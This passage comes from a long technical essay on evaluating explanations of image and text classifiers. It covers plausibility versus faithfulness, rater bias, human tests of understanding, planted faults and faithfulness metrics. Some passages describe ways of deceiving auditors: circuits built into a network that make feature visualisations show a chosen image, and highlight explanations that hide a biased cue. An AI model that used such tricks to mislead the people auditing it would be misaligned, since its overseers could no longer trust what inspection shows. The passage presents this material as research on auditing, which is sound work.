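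They also prove that if the plausibility of such explanations is unrelated to whether the predictions are right, a person and a classifier together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. For example, suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. The person accepts half of the predictions because their explanations look good, and answers the other half alone. If the explanations look equally good for right and wrong predictions, and the person does no better than usual on the rejected half, the team is right 85% of the time, compared with 90% if the person had accepted every prediction.

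In two medical imaging tasks that Jin and colleagues studied earlier, plausibility didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions. The link was somewhat stronger in a brain tumour grading task, where plausibility and prediction quality had correlations of around 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 explanation methods. Jin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

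Jin and colleagues would still use plausibility to make explanations useful, for example by making them look less convincing when the prediction is wrong. This could help users, but it wouldn't make the explanations faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes an imaginary system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights would help users tell when the classifier is right, although they have nothing to do with how it decided.

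On the other side, *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility a necessary condition for every purpose of explanation, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes it among the properties an explanation should have. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) questions whether explanations should aim for strict accuracy about the algorithm, because users never said they wanted to understand its mechanics. But one expert quoted in that paper warned that a false explanation could be more fatal in critical medical uses, and the paper treats plausibility as only one of several qualities.

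This side is right that people must be able to understand an explanation. A list such as "neuron 595, neuron 1,204, neuron 88" with exact contributions is faithful, but almost nobody could use it. Faithful explanations can also fail in less obvious ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) showed this in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* for text classifiers with two parts. The first part highlights some words, and the second classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had regarded the highlights as faithful because the second part receives nothing else.

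But the first part can pass on the answer in a code, for example by highlighting words near the start for one class and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this was possible by training another classifier on only the positions of the highlights. On film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it reached 69% with the highlights from one method and 54% with those from another. This doesn't prove that the original classifiers used such a code, but a user reading the highlighted words would not know that the positions carried information.

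Jacovi and Goldberg still reject plausibility as the remedy, and they illustrate why with an invented film review. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The classifier labels the review negative because of the word "Iran", which often occurred in negative reviews in its training data. If its designers also trained the first part, which highlights words, to choose the ones a person would, it could reach its decision from "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed", so the reader would see a reasonable mistake instead of a prejudice. They suggest a more modest explanation, in which the classifier first decides from the full text, then highlights some words as evidence, and finally checks that those words alone lead to the same decision.

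The claim that intelligibility requires plausibility is also too strong. Jin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a bee by the flowers around it. A heatmap over the petals may puzzle people, but adding the caption "flowers" lets them understand what the classifier did, even though they think flowers are a poor reason to answer "bee". Similarly, the explanation that the hummingbird classifier looks for bird feeders is easy to understand but sounds wrong, and it is one of the most useful things an auditor could learn. It therefore makes sense to test faithfulness first, and then ask people which of the faithful explanations they can follow.

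Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek measured the two properties separately in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024). Their system finds the ten neurons that contributed most to a ResNet-18's prediction, describes what each one detects and uses a language model to turn the descriptions into a short text. Ten annotators rated these texts and those of two other systems from 1 to 5. An image-captioning system, which doesn't use any information about the classifier's neurons, was rated the easiest to understand (4.32, against 3.71 for the new method) but less convincing (2.08 against 3.07).

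In a separate test, annotators read an explanation and picked up to five neurons from a list with descriptions. Masking the chosen neurons changed 66% of the predictions when the explanations came from the new method, and about 20% when they came from either of the others. The test favours the new method somewhat, because its explanations paraphrase the descriptions in the list. Still, only the masking test could show that the most readable explanations contained so little information about the network.

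### When approval adds no information

The third and fourth points on the opening list concern the network, and raters have no view of it. Some invented numbers show what happens when they approve a list anyway. Suppose an auditor picks the 20 features that most resemble "hummingbird". Removal tests would show that 12 of them drive the prediction and 8 don't, but nobody has run those tests yet. The raters approve 90% of both groups, because both look right:

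| | Drive the prediction | Don't drive it | Total | Share that drive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before asking | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% |
| Approved | 10.8 | 7.2 | 18 | 60% |
| Rejected | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 60% |

On average, 10.8 of the 18 approved features are correct. The auditor can now report that people approved 90% of the features, but the share of correct features on the list is still 60%, the same as before anyone was asked.

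Bayes' rule gives the general form. Writing $D$ for "drives the prediction" and $A$ for "approved",

$$\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(\text{not }D\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(A\mid\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}$$

The middle fraction compares the approval rates of the two groups. Here it is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at 12 to 8. If the raters had approved only 45% of the features that don't drive the prediction, the fraction would be 2, and 10.8 of 14.4 approvals would be correct, or 75%. Approvals help identify the right features only when the two rates differ, and a high overall approval rate doesn't show whether they do.

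More raters would make this worse in one respect, because agreement would rise without the explanation becoming more accurate. If five people judge each feature independently and the majority decides, the approval rate rises from 90% to about 99% in both groups. Nearly all 20 features then pass, but still only 60% of the approved features drive the prediction.

The two rates are equal because the auditor's ranking had already selected features for resemblance. Raters also judge mainly by resemblance, so their ratings added little. Without that selection, ratings can be informative, as the crowd workers' were in *FIND*, although acting on such ratings also made the abuse classifier more biased.

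An auditor can detect the problem by mixing in decoys, which are features that resemble the class but barely affect its logit, like the invented red-flower unit. If the raters approve the decoys as often as the features that passed a removal test, their approval is not evidence of what drives the prediction.

### Rejecting features that the network uses

Ranking by contribution avoids this problem, but raters can then make the opposite error and reject features that do drive the prediction. Suppose all 20 features on a new list drive the prediction. Fifteen are parts of the bird, and five are shortcuts such as the feeder. If the raters approve 90% of the bird parts and 10% of the shortcuts, they approve 14 features on average. A spot check of the approved list would find no mistakes, because every feature on it does drive the prediction. But the raters have removed an average of 4.5 of the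 5 shortcuts, and finding shortcuts may have been the reason for the audit.

According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), the cause is that plausibility metrics compare an explanation with what people already know, which is independent of the model. When a model uses cues that people don't use, a faithful explanation gets a low score for including them. The flaw is hard to notice as long as the model's cues match people's.

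Expertise changes which features people reject. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that how well people can judge an explanation depends on their background, and that several different explanations may be valid for an ambiguous task. Wojciechowski and colleagues found such a difference between five researchers in explainable AI and five non-experts. The researchers rated the captioning system's texts 1.74 for how much insight they gave into the decision, while the non-experts rated them 2.14. For the new method, the researchers gave the higher rating, 3.40 against 2.94. With only five people in each group, these numbers are rough, but they suggest that a plausibility score depends partly on who gives it.

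Wrongly rejected features leave a gap in the explanation that an auditor can measure. The four invented hummingbird units contribute 3.95 to the logit on average. If raters reject the feeder unit, the remaining three contribute 2.60, leaving about a third of the total unexplained. A fall like this after a round of feedback means that people have removed something the network uses. The auditor should also run removal and isolation tests on the rejected features, because testing only the approved ones cannot reveal this error.

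### When the pictures mislead

In the cases so far, raters saw accurate evidence of what each feature detects. If the pictures or texts they see are unrepresentative, the second point on the opening list no longer holds, and even careful raters will agree on the wrong name.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found such a case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran sentences from four collections of text, including Wikipedia and a collection of books, through the language model BERT and looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often shared an obvious pattern, but its top sentences from another could share a different pattern that looked just as clear. Directions that combine several neurons had the same problem.

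The researchers trace the illusion partly to the collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to something complicated, the sentences in a collection that activate it most strongly may share a simple property only because of what that collection happens to contain. Raters who see only one collection could therefore agree perfectly on an explanation that reflects the collection as much as the neuron.

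An ImageNet class is an even narrower set of images. Singla and Feizi checked more photographs and showed that a feature kept its meaning within the class, but not that it would mean the same thing elsewhere. To test that, an auditor could take the feature's top examples from two or three unrelated collections and have different raters name the feature from each. If the names differ, none of them is safe to use outside the collection it came from.

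Feature visualisations seem to avoid this problem, because an algorithm synthesises the image instead of choosing it from a collection. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that they can mislead in a different way. They built small circuits into a network that work roughly as follows:

1. One part of the circuit detects whether the input is a natural image or the kind of image that arises during visualisation.
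2. On natural images, the unit responds as it did before.
3. During visualisation, the circuit suppresses the normal response and lets the unit respond to a picture that the researchers chose in advance.

The visualisation then shows the chosen picture, which is unrelated to how the unit behaves on photographs. A rater cannot notice this, because the picture is clear and the unit does respond to it.

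Nobody builds such circuits into a network by accident, so the demonstration matters mainly to auditors who receive a network from someone with a reason to deceive them. But Geirhos and colleagues also report a milder version of the problem in ordinary networks, which process visualisations quite differently from natural images. This suggests checking whether a visualisation and the feature's top photographs excite the feature through mostly the same channels in earlier layers. If the channels are mostly different, the visualisation is a poor guide to what the feature does on photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues checked each feature against real photographs as well as the synthesised image.

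Even an accurate description can belong to a feature that the network never learned, so the third point can fail. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described each latent, and an automated test measured how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. In many settings, the latents of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones.

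A random network still passes on information about its input, so texts that contain the same word tend to produce similar activity. An autoencoder can find that similarity and give the word its own latent, which is easy to describe. The result therefore doesn't show that the latents of trained models are meaningless. In a later version of the paper, the researchers recommend random baselines as a routine check, together with measures of how abstract a latent is, because a latent that tracks a single word can appear without any training. For ranked lists, a good description doesn't by itself show that the network learned the latent, since random networks also have many latents that are easy to describe.

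The same worry arose earlier with heatmaps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones and found that some methods' heatmaps hardly changed. An auditor can test the whole procedure the same way by also running it on a copy of the classifier with random weights and showing raters both sets of features without saying which is which. The auditor can credit training only with the amount by which the trained network's approval rate exceeds the random network's.

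### Seeing the class name first

Expectations can influence what people see in an ambiguous picture. A rater who reads "hummingbird" and then sees a small bright patch near a flower may report a bird's throat, while someone who reads "daisy" may report a petal. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, repeats an earlier warning about this bias in heatmaps, where people may mistake highlighted edges for an explanation of the class. The edges of a hummingbird look like a hummingbird, but a simple edge detector would find them without using any information about birds.

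Agreement between raters can't reveal bias from the class name, because they all read the same one. Both large ImageNet screenings showed raters the class name, so we can't tell from their results how much it influenced what people saw.

A small experiment could measure how much a class name influences raters' descriptions. The auditor picks features whose top examples come from several classes, then tells half of the raters that a feature belongs to "hummingbird" and the other half that it belongs to "daisy". Both groups see the same pictures and describe what the feature responds to. If their descriptions differ, the difference comes from the name, and the auditor should discard the descriptions raters wrote after seeing the class and collect new ones without it.

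### What giving feedback does to the rater

Raters also change during the procedure, and the work of correcting a system may affect how they feel about it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested this with 153 crowd workers. Each worker reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes drawn around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand to control the mistakes, but presented them as a system's output. Every worker saw 18 mistakes in total. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the rounds for some workers, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

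In half of the conditions, workers could correct the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections. In the other half, workers only said whether each result was right. Workers who made corrections thought the system was less accurate (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01) and trusted it less (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01). These effects were fairly small, accounting for about 3.5% and 5% of the variation in the answers. They didn't depend on whether the system seemed to improve, although the researchers had expected workers to gain trust when it did. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember mistakes better after spending effort on them.

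The workers who made corrections both did more work than the others and believed that the system was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), by the same researchers, separated these factors. Its first experiment had 107 participants in four groups and kept accuracy at 80% throughout. Believing that the system was updating made no significant difference. Participants who corrected boxes judged the system's change more negatively than those who didn't (p < 0.05), but the differences in perceived accuracy (p = 0.050) and trust weren't significant. The data for two of the four groups also came from 2020. The abstract still states that feedback lowered both perceived accuracy and trust, a claim that rests mainly on the earlier experiment.

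The other two experiments are closer to judging features. A simple classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that contributed most to each decision. Some participants only reviewed the results, some corrected the labels, and some also replaced the five words with their own. The researchers had sabotaged the classifier so that it treated "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history. Participants who gave feedback did not trust the classifier less, either among the 144 crowd workers in the second experiment or the 94 students in the third.

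Honeycutt and colleagues think subjectivity explains the difference. Whether a box contains a face has a definite answer, so correcting the box feels like fixing a machine's mistake. Which five words best identify a passage is partly a matter of opinion, and choosing them may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary subjectivity on its own. The text task also came with explanations, used fewer items and, in the third experiment, had different participants, and any of these could have affected the results.

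Participants' opinions of the classifier improved even though it stayed the same, which is the more worrying result for anyone running the loop. In both text experiments, participants thought it became more accurate from the first round to the last. In the third experiment, where the order of the passages varied, they also rated its five words as more relevant by the end (p < 0.001). This happened whether or not they gave feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people adjusted their own thinking to match the system as they got used to it.

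A rise in approval after a revision is therefore poor evidence that the revision helped. Raters who see the list for "hummingbird", send corrections and then like the next list better may just have become used to such lists. A control group can separate the two explanations. In the second round, some raters get the revised list and others get the original again, with the same wait and the same message. If approval rises equally in both groups, the revision did not cause the rise. Trust ratings need the same control, since the face-detection results suggest that correcting mistakes can lower trust even when the system is getting better.

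## Measuring understanding instead of agreement

People's approval of an explanation can rise while the explanation and the network stay the same, and satisfaction ratings such as those in the INV survey have no wrong answers. Researchers test what people have learned about a network with questions whose answers they can check, where merely liking the explanation doesn't help. For example, they ask which of two photographs activates a feature more strongly.

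The score needs a comparison, because people can often answer correctly without help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as the difference it makes on examples that raters haven't seen before:

$$\text{utility}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

If raters choosing between two options predict correctly 80% of the time with an explanation and 65% without one, the explanation adds 15 percentage points, even though their score with it is 30 points above chance.

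### Predicting activations

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can predict the activations of channels in GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network. Each trial had three steps:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it least.
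2. Two new photographs appear, one from each end of the channel's range.
3. The participant picks the one that activates the channel more.

The reference images were either real photographs or feature visualisations. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with visualisations. With no references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with visualisations, and those who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't.

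The researchers made the task as easy as they could, and it doesn't test whether people know what activates the feature. A rater who thinks a feature detects hummingbirds when it actually detects feeders would still correctly choose a hummingbird at a feeder over a truck.

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested causal understanding directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. For a feeder feature, the correct choice would be the copy where the feeder is still visible, even if the square hides the bird.

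Crowd workers scored 67% with visualisations, 67% with photographs and 60% with no reference images. The study had 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of the five main conditions. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. Always picking the copy in which the main object is less covered would have scored 63%. Most of what people got right therefore didn't depend on the explanation, and an auditor who compared 67% with the 50% expected by chance would have overstated its benefit. The test also leaves out causes that a single square can't isolate, such as two cues that matter only together.

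Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, returned to the easier test to compare nine networks. More than 1,900 people answered questions about 767 units. With real photographs as references, they scored around 80% on every network. Larger networks and more training data did not make the units easier to understand, and no network did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine.

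The researchers then made the test harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply with real references and fell almost to 50% with visualisations. This fits Zaigrajew and colleagues' finding that LINE's names described a neuron's strongest responses well but predicted its activation over a whole dataset poorly. A rater who has studied five top-activating photographs may know little about how the feature behaves on the other 1,295 images of the class.

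### Correcting the baseline

Another weakness of the two-choice test is that people can beat chance by working out what a feature is not about and eliminating one of the options. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with a control experiment. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the feature's range, which convey almost nothing about it. Guessing would give a score of 50%, but 62 people scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 46 people scored 53.6% on a vision transformer.

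In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer, 83% to 80%. But the transformer did better relative to its own baseline, scoring about 26 points above it, compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two tasks that offer no options to eliminate. Participants see a feature visualisation, nine top-activating photographs and their heatmaps. In one task, they click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence.

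The clicking task is scored against a heatmap of the new photograph. If $p$ is the share of pixels with an activation no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the heatmap's mean activation, the score is

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex]\dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the feature is active only in a small area of the photograph, so that its mean activation is at the 80th percentile. A click at the 90th percentile then scores 0.75. A click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as chance. But random clicks on this photograph would average only 0.35, because four-fifths of the picture is below the mean. People don't click randomly either, and many would choose the main object, so a group that sees no references would be a more useful baseline.

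The 377 participants whose answers counted gave about 13,400 responses on six vision transformers. The median clicking score was 86 out of 100 for a ViT-B trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels. DINOv2 was one of the least understandable models, but people were slightly more confident in their descriptions of its features than of any other model's, so a survey of confidence alone would have ranked it first.

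Colin and colleagues chose the three features that contributed most to each prediction, so their test covers the kind of feature that a contribution ranking shows to raters. But participants only had to say where a feature is active or what it represents. Someone could score perfectly on a feeder feature without knowing whether it raises or lowers the "hummingbird" logit. The heatmap used as the answer key may also be wrong, although a different heatmap method ranked the models in much the same order.

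### Automated versions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about \$25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore automated the two-choice test, replacing the participant with a measure of visual similarity. Its scores correlate well with human ones and, according to the project's page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reproduce the human ranking of the nine networks. But those human scores are the uncorrected ones, so the agreement doesn't show that the automated test avoids the same shortcut.

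Automated tests for language models usually start from a written description of the feature. In simulation scoring, a language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each word of a text, and researchers correlate these predictions with the real activations. The version in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses ten levels, from no connection with the description to the strongest possible instance of it. In detection scoring, the model only predicts which texts activate the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that this simpler task, together with open-source models, made the process about 150 times cheaper.

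A language model may also get answers right from patterns in the test data, without using the description. An auditor can check this by giving the model another feature's description. If the score barely changes, it doesn't measure the quality of the description. Automated scores are useful for screening thousands of features, but a description that helps a language model may still confuse the people who use it.

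### Predicting the network's answers

A rater may know exactly what a feature detects and still be unable to predict the network's answer. Tests that ask raters to predict the output measure this ability.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. In the main task, participants saw one photograph with four predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't recognise the object and choose its name. Participants were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a second task, which showed one prediction at a time, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. The study had nearly 1,000 participants and covered four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM heatmaps.

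Participants nevertheless preferred a model with explanations, and wanted one without explanations to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would switch. If explanations rarely help people notice mistakes, this preference could lead them to choose a less accurate model for little benefit.

A low score on this task doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because whether a prediction is right depends on what is in the photograph as well as on how the network works. If a network relies on the feeder whether or not a hummingbird is present, a faithful heatmap marks the feeder in both cases, and participants can't distinguish them by the mark alone. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects to how HIVE presents networks that compare an image with stored examples, called prototypes. HIVE separates the prototypes by class and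 hides their activation values, so participants don't see the process many such networks use to reach an answer.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked people to predict the network's answer whether or not it was correct. Their test works as follows:

1. Participants study photographs together with the network's predictions and explanations of them.
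2. The explanations disappear, and participants predict the network's answers for new photographs.
3. Separate groups do the same after studying only the predictions, or after studying predictions with an uninformative heatmap.

Hiding the explanations in the second step matters because they can give away the answer. If a heatmap were drawn in red for one class and blue for the other, people could make perfect predictions without learning anything about the network. The uninformative heatmap marks what tends to attract people's eyes, regardless of the network, so it controls for the possibility that any heatmap makes people look more carefully.

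The study collected data from 1,150 participants on three two-class tasks, with about 30 people per group. These are the averages over three sessions for two of the six methods and the two comparison groups (SmoothGrad averages gradient heatmaps over noisy copies of the image):

| Studied with | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Difficult ImageNet images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
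| Uninformative heatmaps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

In the first task, the network used the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by about 21 points, so they had learned something they could apply to new photographs. The heatmaps helped less on leaves, which non-experts find hard to classify. On the ImageNet task, where the network had misclassified half of the images, none of the six methods helped noticeably more than predictions alone.

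The same explanation method can therefore help on one task and fail on another, so an auditor shouldn't assume a score from a published study applies to a new task. The test also doesn't show which rule people learned. Someone might predict the husky classifier's output well from the brightness of the photograph, without noticing the snow.

### Concept models as decision support

Concept bottleneck models first detect a short list of named concepts, then calculate the class from those concepts alone. This makes their reasoning easier to test, because a user can switch a wrongly detected concept on or off and see whether the prediction changes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps people make better decisions.

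The 705 participants classified either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or birds as one of two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly. They received one of four levels of support:

| Support | Emails, accuracy | Sparrows, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class only | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
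| Predicted class and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Guessing would give 50%, but someone who copied the model every time would score 80%. The group that saw only the predicted class scored about 80%. Showing the concepts raised accuracy by two to four points, but in the main comparisons these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Leaving them out raised the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the group given only the predicted class. The people who chose to edit may have been more motivated to begin with, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gain, because leaving out the same kind of participant made no difference on emails. They suggest that concepts help most when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to see, as with the colour of a bird's chest.

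The participants who edited concepts also rated the model lower than the class-only group did on one of eight trust questions, about whether it could outperform a novice. An auditor who measured only trust would have counted this against the editable concepts, even though these participants made more accurate decisions on sparrows.

This experiment measures the quality of the final decision, which is what a user cares about, but not how well people understand the network. A participant can improve by noticing that "striped chest" is wrong without knowing how much weight the model gives it. The concept detector is also an ordinary neural network, so the list of concepts doesn't show why the detector found a stripe.

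### Finding a fault that someone planted

Asking people to predict a network's outputs tests whether they know what it does in particular cases. An auditor usually wants them to find out *why* it makes mistakes, which is hard to score on an ordinary network because nobody has a complete list of its faults. If raters find three shortcuts, nobody knows how many they missed.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves. They might put a coloured mark on every training photograph of one class, so that the network learns to use the mark. Or they might plant a trojan, a rare trigger that makes the network give a chosen answer. They then show people the explanation and ask what is wrong with the network. Since the researchers know the answer, they can count the faults people miss as well as those they find.

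The accuracy expected from guessing depends on the form of the question. If raters choose from ten possible faults, a guess is right 10% of the time. If they describe the fault in their own words, the chance level is unclear, because they can guess common faults such as "the background" without looking at the explanation. Some of the networks should have no planted fault, because otherwise a rater who calls every network faulty would appear to have detected every fault.

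The husky and wolf task is close to this design, since the researchers chose a dataset that leads a network to use the background. The heatmaps helped people predict that network's answers, although the task didn't ask them to name the fault. Colin and colleagues also describe an experiment with synthetic images in which the researchers controlled the attributes that biased the classifier. Participants had to identify those attributes, and none of the explanations based on concepts or altered images made them more accurate than they were without explanations. So the evidence is mixed, and a method that helps people anticipate the effects of a fault may not help them find it.

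Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers often plant one strong signal with a clear outline, and participants know that something is wrong. The auditor has to notice the feeder among feathers, flowers and leaves without being told that it is there.

Planted faults can also be harder to find. A trojan's trigger may be absent from every ordinary photograph, so a feature that detects it will have misleading top-activating examples. The feeder, in contrast, is in many training photographs, and anyone who knows that hummingbirds visit feeders might suspect it. A planted fault is therefore most informative when it resembles the faults an auditor expects in size, frequency and subtlety. Planting several faults of varying strength would also show at what point people stop finding them.

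*Understanding AI from the Inside* also defines debugging utility, which is how much more often people fix an error with an explanation than without it. To measure this, an auditor would have two groups repair the same faulty network, only one of them with the explanation, and compare their success rates. The auditor would still need to test the repaired networks for new mistakes.

### Why faithfulness measures can't settle the matter

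Measuring faithfulness automatically would be cheaper than involving people, but the many measures of it don't always agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Two of them are sufficiency (keep only what the explanation names, and the score should barely drop) and comprehensiveness (remove it, and the score should drop a lot), applied here to parts of the input. The following invented probabilities for "hummingbird" show how they can disagree:

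| Visible in the photograph | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Bird, feeder and red flowers | 0.95 |
| Bird only | 0.60 |
| Feeder only | 0.30 |
| Feeder and red flowers | 0.90 |
| Bird and red flowers | 0.70 |

One explanation names the bird and the other names the feeder. Keeping only the bird lowers the probability by 0.35, while keeping only the feeder lowers it by 0.65, so sufficiency favours the bird. Removing the bird lowers the probability by just 0.05, while removing the feeder lowers it by 0.25, so comprehensiveness favours the feeder. The measures disagree because the bird is the better cue on its own, but the feeder and red flowers together can almost replace it.

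The third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each part of the input a number. For a change $I$ to the input $x$, it compares the change in score $s$ that the numbers $\phi$ predict with the change that actually occurs:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(\phi^{T}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

A lower value is better. The result depends on which changes the researcher tries, since numbers that predict the effect of slight blurring may not predict the effect of removing a whole object.

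Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" doesn't fully specify what to measure, so the purpose of the explanation has to determine the choice. They apply this to the notices US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons for the decision. The legal purpose of these notices supports some choices of measure but leaves others open. In the feeder example, an auditor should use sufficiency to test whether a feeder alone can trigger the answer, and comprehensiveness to test whether the answer depends on it. Choosing the measure that gives the best score would defeat the purpose of testing.

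Even a well-chosen automatic measure doesn't test whether people understand an explanation. In Colin and colleagues' 2021 experiments, none of the faithfulness measures predicted which explanations would help people. Failures were better predicted by how complex a heatmap looked and how hard it was to see what it marked. An auditor needs automatic measures to check the explanation against the network and human tests to check what people learn from it.

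### Testing one round of feedback

The same ideas can show whether a round of feedback improved people's understanding of the hummingbird classifier. Suppose raters have corrected the names and groupings of its top features, and the network hasn't changed. An auditor could test the revised explanation like this:

1. Set aside pairs of photographs that played no part in the ranking, the display or the feedback. For each pair, record which photograph gets the higher "hummingbird" logit.
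2. Choose the pairs so that ordinary knowledge isn't enough. In half of them, the photograph that looks less like a hummingbird should have the higher logit, for instance because it shows a feeder.
3. Recruit new participants, since the people who gave the feedback have already had practice, and assign them to groups at random.
4. Ask everyone to predict the higher logit for half of the pairs before they see any explanation.
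5. Give one group the revised explanation and another the original. A third group gets a shuffled explanation, with features and pictures taken from other classes but the same layout and length. The last group gets no explanation. Everyone spends the same time studying the same example photographs and their logits.
6. Take the explanations away and test everyone on the other half of the pairs. Half of the participants should get the two sets in the opposite order, in case one set is harder.

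Because of the second step, someone who always picks the more hummingbird-like photograph scores 50%, the same as someone who guesses. The group without an explanation shows how much people improve from practice and studying the examples. The shuffled group also shows how much they improve from having something that looks like an explanation.

Suppose each group has 60 people, who answer 20 questions before and 20 after, with these invented results:

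| Group | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revised explanation | 51% | 67% | 16 points |
| Original explanation | 50% | 61% | 11 points |
| Shuffled explanation | 51% | 56% | 5 points |
| No explanation | 50% | 54% | 4 points |

People gain 16 points from the revised explanation and about 5 from a shuffled one, so the revised explanation's content accounts for about 11 points. The feedback accounts for only 5, the difference between the revised and original explanations.

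Whether these differences are reliable depends on how much the results vary by chance. With $n$ independent two-choice questions, guessing gives $n/2$ correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. For 100 questions, that is 50 correct answers with a standard deviation of 5. A score of 65 is therefore three standard deviations above chance:

$$\frac{65-50}{\sqrt{100\times0.5\times0.5}}=\frac{15}{5}=3$$

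Guessing would produce 65 or more correct answers out of 100 less than twice in 1,000 attempts. But if people get 60% right with no explanation, as they did in the occlusion experiment, the expected score is 60 and the standard deviation is 4.9. A score of 65 is then only one standard deviation above the baseline, which is very little evidence that the explanation helped.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, and repeated answers from one person usually aren't. If a rater decides that the network likes anything red, that one idea affects every pair with red flowers in it. Twenty correct answers may then reflect a single lucky idea. A common correction divides the number of answers by

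$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

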